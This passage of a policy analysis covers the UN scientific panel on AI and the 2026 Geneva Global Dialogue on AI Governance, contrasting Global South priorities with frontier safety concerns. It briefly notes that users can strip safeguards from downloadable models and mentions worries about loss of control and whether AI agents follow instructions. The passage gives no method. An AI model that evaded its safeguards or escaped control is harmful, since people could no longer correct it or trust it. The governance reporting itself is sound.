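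The same document includes much of what the critics want. The panel attributes the Global South's greater exposure to AI's risks partly to its reliance on foreign software and a shortage of the data needed to make systems work well there. On the AI divide, it reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. But it adds that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up, so attending the main meetings does not ensure that a government understands the technology it is governing.

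These concerns conflict over models that anyone can download. The panel recognises that such models are valuable for sovereignty, but also that people may remove their safeguards without the developer being able to see or stop it. A health minister in Dakar and an official worried about cyberattacks could both quote the panel accurately while disagreeing about whether companies should publish their best models.

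As its mandate requires, the panel does not take sides in the dispute. It suggests steps that would serve both sides, including setting up national and regional safety institutes, lending technical experts to regulators, and creating the Global Fund on AI that Guterres proposed. It thinks countries may have to pool data, computing power and money to develop AI at all.

The people promoting the report stressed different parts of it. In the press release from the UN (2026), Yoshua Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would avoid catastrophic harm as its capabilities grew. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said AI would not close divides by itself and that its benefits went to places that already had institutions, skills and data. Neither statement misrepresents the report, but a government that accepted both would still have to decide which problem to spend money on.

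### What the panel says it does not know

Most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and the United Nations panel warns that economic policy based on it may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. The panel also says that researchers have paid too little attention to the politics of critical minerals, which Congo and South Africa raised in the September speeches.

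The same gap weakens the panel's finding that poorer countries are disproportionately exposed, so the finding must rest more on reasoning about weak institutions than on measured harm. The panel's members also agreed only broadly with the report and do not have to endorse every point.

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to act, but it may arrive too late to be useful. People usually make this argument about frontier dangers, where proof could come only after a disaster. It also applies to harms in poorer countries, since a good study of welfare algorithms in Kampala may not appear for a very long time. The difference is that researchers could measure wrongly refused benefits now if somebody paid them.

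### What the South Centre wanted from the panel

Danish works for the South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, but the requests to the panel are Danish's own. The paper appeared in April, while the panel was working on its report.

Danish's most ambitious request is for the panel to determine how much economic value companies extract from the Global South's data, and how the countries the data comes from could keep more of that value. Danish also wants the panel to work out who benefits and who loses as AI spreads, including whether the gains come from higher productivity or from replacing workers.

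Danish also asks the panel to assess access to AI, particularly frontier models, and to judge whether existing ways of sharing AI's benefits work or whether countries need new ones. Finally, Danish asks the panel to map the many forums that discuss AI governance, including safety, and check whether they fairly consider the priorities of developing countries.

The map would be fairly easy to draw and would replace the ageing figure of 118. The value of data would be much harder to establish, because a single user's records are worth very little and one cannot tell from a model trained on billions of documents what any one country's contribution was worth. Since the panel's mandate is to analyse existing research, it could not easily estimate this value until economists had done the research. Danish also wants the panel to advocate funding for developing countries' participation, which is hard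 to reconcile with a rule against prescribing policy.

None of the three priorities in Danish's paper is catastrophic risk, and its requests mention frontier models only as something countries need access to. The panel's report is therefore much closer to the frontier agenda. It is also more useful to a Southern government than a report based on the paper's priorities would have been, because that government needs to know whether the AI agents it is about to buy will follow its instructions.

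### The safety session in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations attended, according to the co-chairs' summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The EJIL: Talk! account gives a figure of more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. By either count, far more governments attended than had endorsed any summit text.

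The organisers asked the safety session, held on the second morning, to discuss trustworthy AI and whether different countries' rules can work together ("interoperability"). UN Web TV's *Thematic discussion 3* describes the intended results as practical insights and possible priorities for the co-chairs to consider, so the session was not meant to settle these issues.

Compatibility between sets of AI rules matters to anyone who has to apply them. In the transcript of the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, Syed Ahmed of the Indian company Infosys described trying to use AI to match one set of rules to another. Both the international standards body ISO and the European Union require transparency. By Ahmed's account, ISO requires a company to be able to explain its model, while the EU requires records such as system logs. A small firm in Accra could therefore meet one requirement and still fail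 the other.

Bogantes, who co-chaired the session, said that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." Countries and companies with the most computing power have more say over which risks people measure, which languages they test and whose certificates count. A narrow list of harms can therefore persist without anyone setting out to exclude the rest, because laboratories study what they have the equipment and staff to study, and other people then treat the results as describing the whole problem.

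Costa Rica wanted countries to agree on a few practical things before the 2027 meeting:

- shared terms
- comparable classes of risk
- consistent documentation
- compatible incident reports
- methods for testing in many languages

Bogantes did not want identical laws, and pointed out that 5G networks reached 70% of people in the Asia-Pacific region in 2025, compared with 12% in Africa. But she said that respect for national differences must not become an excuse for systems that cannot recognise one another's safeguards.

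Pakistan's delegate was more suspicious, saying that governments had to be clear about "how safety is defined, by whom, and for whose interest" and that most of the world has no voice in the national institutes that set the standards. Pakistan wanted the UN to develop safety norms instead. Its best argument was that if only the countries that build AI can test it, everyone else has to accept assurances they cannot check, so the capacity to evaluate AI should count as part of safety. This argument holds whichever harms a country puts first, since it needs evaluators to check claims about bioweapons as much as claims about how a model behaves in Urdu.

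South Africa was less critical of existing rules. Its delegate credited the OECD's principles, the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima process with helping to establish a shared baseline on safety, although poorer countries had little part in writing any of them. The delegate also warned that pursuing digital sovereignty, which South Africa considers legitimate, could produce regulatory silos and uneven standards. Many speeches at the General Assembly that September did not include this warning.

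Other speakers disagreed about which harms deserve attention. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, which helps people document human rights abuses on video, said the instinct was to focus on catastrophic risk when the most widespread harm, people's inability to tell what is real, had already arrived. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report later replied, in effect, that nobody could dismiss frontier risks as speculation, given the evidence from laboratory studies and real incidents. Brazil's delegate called trustworthy AI a political, social and developmental challenge as well as a technical one, and said people must keep final control over decisions including those about credit, healthcare and public services.

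Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that AI incident reports should record who was harmed as well as which model was involved, so that investigators could later arrange a remedy. Incident databases mostly rely on news articles, so this would improve the evidence for almost every factual claim in the dispute.

### What the governments agreed

The governments did not negotiate a declaration. The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September in their own names. The UN lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

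- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, so they need sustained investment.
- Human rights matter throughout an AI system's life, and children in particular need protection.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to cooperate.

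None of the four is about testing frontier models or keeping AI under control, although the panel had presented its warnings to the same meeting. Concern about the AI divide fared better than the frontier agenda or the case for redress after deployment. The co-chairs conceded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

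The safety session's co-chairs went further in their reports. Bogantes called for independent evaluation and clear responsibility throughout a system's life, especially where AI affects healthcare, credit or public services. The other co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of Partnership on AI, recommended a shared minimum baseline with open benchmarks and independent testing. These were the co-chairs' own accounts of the discussion, and governments did not have to accept them. That September, Finlay argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that a roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already existed.

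Participants disagreed even about human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all invoked human rights law. The omission does not mean that developing countries are indifferent, because bloc statements leave out whatever some members dislike. In the safety session, Brazil and Bangladesh both called for human rights to be protected. But people who want redress from a welfare office or limits on facial recognition depend on those rights, and they cannot count on the bloc to ask for them.

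EJIL: Talk! described access to technology as the theme most likely to produce commitments. The UN already does a great deal of this work, but it isn't very well coordinated, and a ministry looking for help could have trouble knowing which body to contact. At the closing plenary, a UNESCO official counted 623 AI capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, only 87 of which involved more than one body.

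### Slow, non-binding and hard to attend

A high-level review of the September 2024 Compact is due in September 2027. The scientific panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held for the three years between the Compact and its review, the length would grow by a factor of about 35 to 500, and governments would be reviewing promises they had made about a very different technology.

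The scientific panel has moved faster, producing its first report within four months of its first meeting, and has begun to publish shorter briefs. The Security Council also moved quickly, taking up frontier AI in September 2026, within months of the attack on Hugging Face. But only 15 countries sit on the Council, and five of them hold vetoes, so it has the same unequal representation that the Dialogue was supposed to correct.

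Governments in both the North and the South complained that the Dialogue binds nobody. Bangladesh asked for binding legal obligations. At the closing plenary, in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an Austrian state secretary said, "Good intentions do not stop harm. Rules do." A treaty would be formally stronger, but the United States voted against even the panel's membership and rejects global governance of AI. Rules that the United States refused would not apply to most frontier developers. They could still help with deployment harms by binding governments that use AI on their own citizens, but those governments would have to agree to the limits.

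Campaigners had more access than critics usually say. Individuals and organisations, including governments and companies, sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Each thematic session had a co-chair from outside government, and non-government speakers took turns with states. Getting to Geneva was harder. Geetha Raju of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras could not get a visa at short notice, so a colleague read her statement and told the session why. Linda Bonyo, who founded the African organisation Lawyers Hub and reported back from the human rights session, said visa refusals had also kept out an AI worker, and that no AI workers had spoken in the discussion. She estimated that attending cost about €2,500 for an average African participant and €200 for some of the others.

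Nobody in the human rights session could describe annotators' work from experience. This mattered because most official lists of AI harms already omit annotators' injuries. The 71 organisations behind that month's joint civil-society statement could speak about extraction in general, but a former moderator from Nairobi could have told ministers what the counselling was like.

Campaigners may have even less opportunity to contribute from now on, because the next co-chairs have to hold intergovernmental consultations, in which governments negotiate with one another. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports calls for participation from the outset and for more openness about how the Dialogue sets its agenda. These requests are sensible, because an organisation that gets three minutes to speak after governments have settled the wording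 has little influence.

The UN's defenders reply that no other forum includes every state. The EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls the meeting the first at which all UN members gathered specifically to discuss AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes universal membership as both the UN's main advantage and its main difficulty, since 193 governments tend to agree only on what the least willing will accept.

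The reply is convincing on participation but much less so on the other complaints. Pakistan can question how others define safety, to their faces, without an invitation from Britain or India. But the Dialogue cannot make a safety institute test in Tigrinya, pay an annotator, or stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model. Members can use it to tell governments that these things matter to most of the world, which has some value because the same governments fund the institutes.

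### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. Its co-chairs are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the smallest UN members, and South Korea, which has its own safety institute and hosted the 2024 summit. According to the Center on International Cooperation, they, unlike their predecessors, have to get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The result will feed into the review of the Compact that September. The panel's first full report is also due in 2027.

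Costa Rica's list would be a good place for them to start, because incident reports and multilingual tests would help both people who worry about loss of control and people who worry about bad medical advice. Neither requires the United States to accept a new regulator. An agreement limited to access and capacity would be easier to reach and would satisfy many of the governments that complained of exclusion in September 2026, but it would not help people whose own governments had bought faulty welfare systems.
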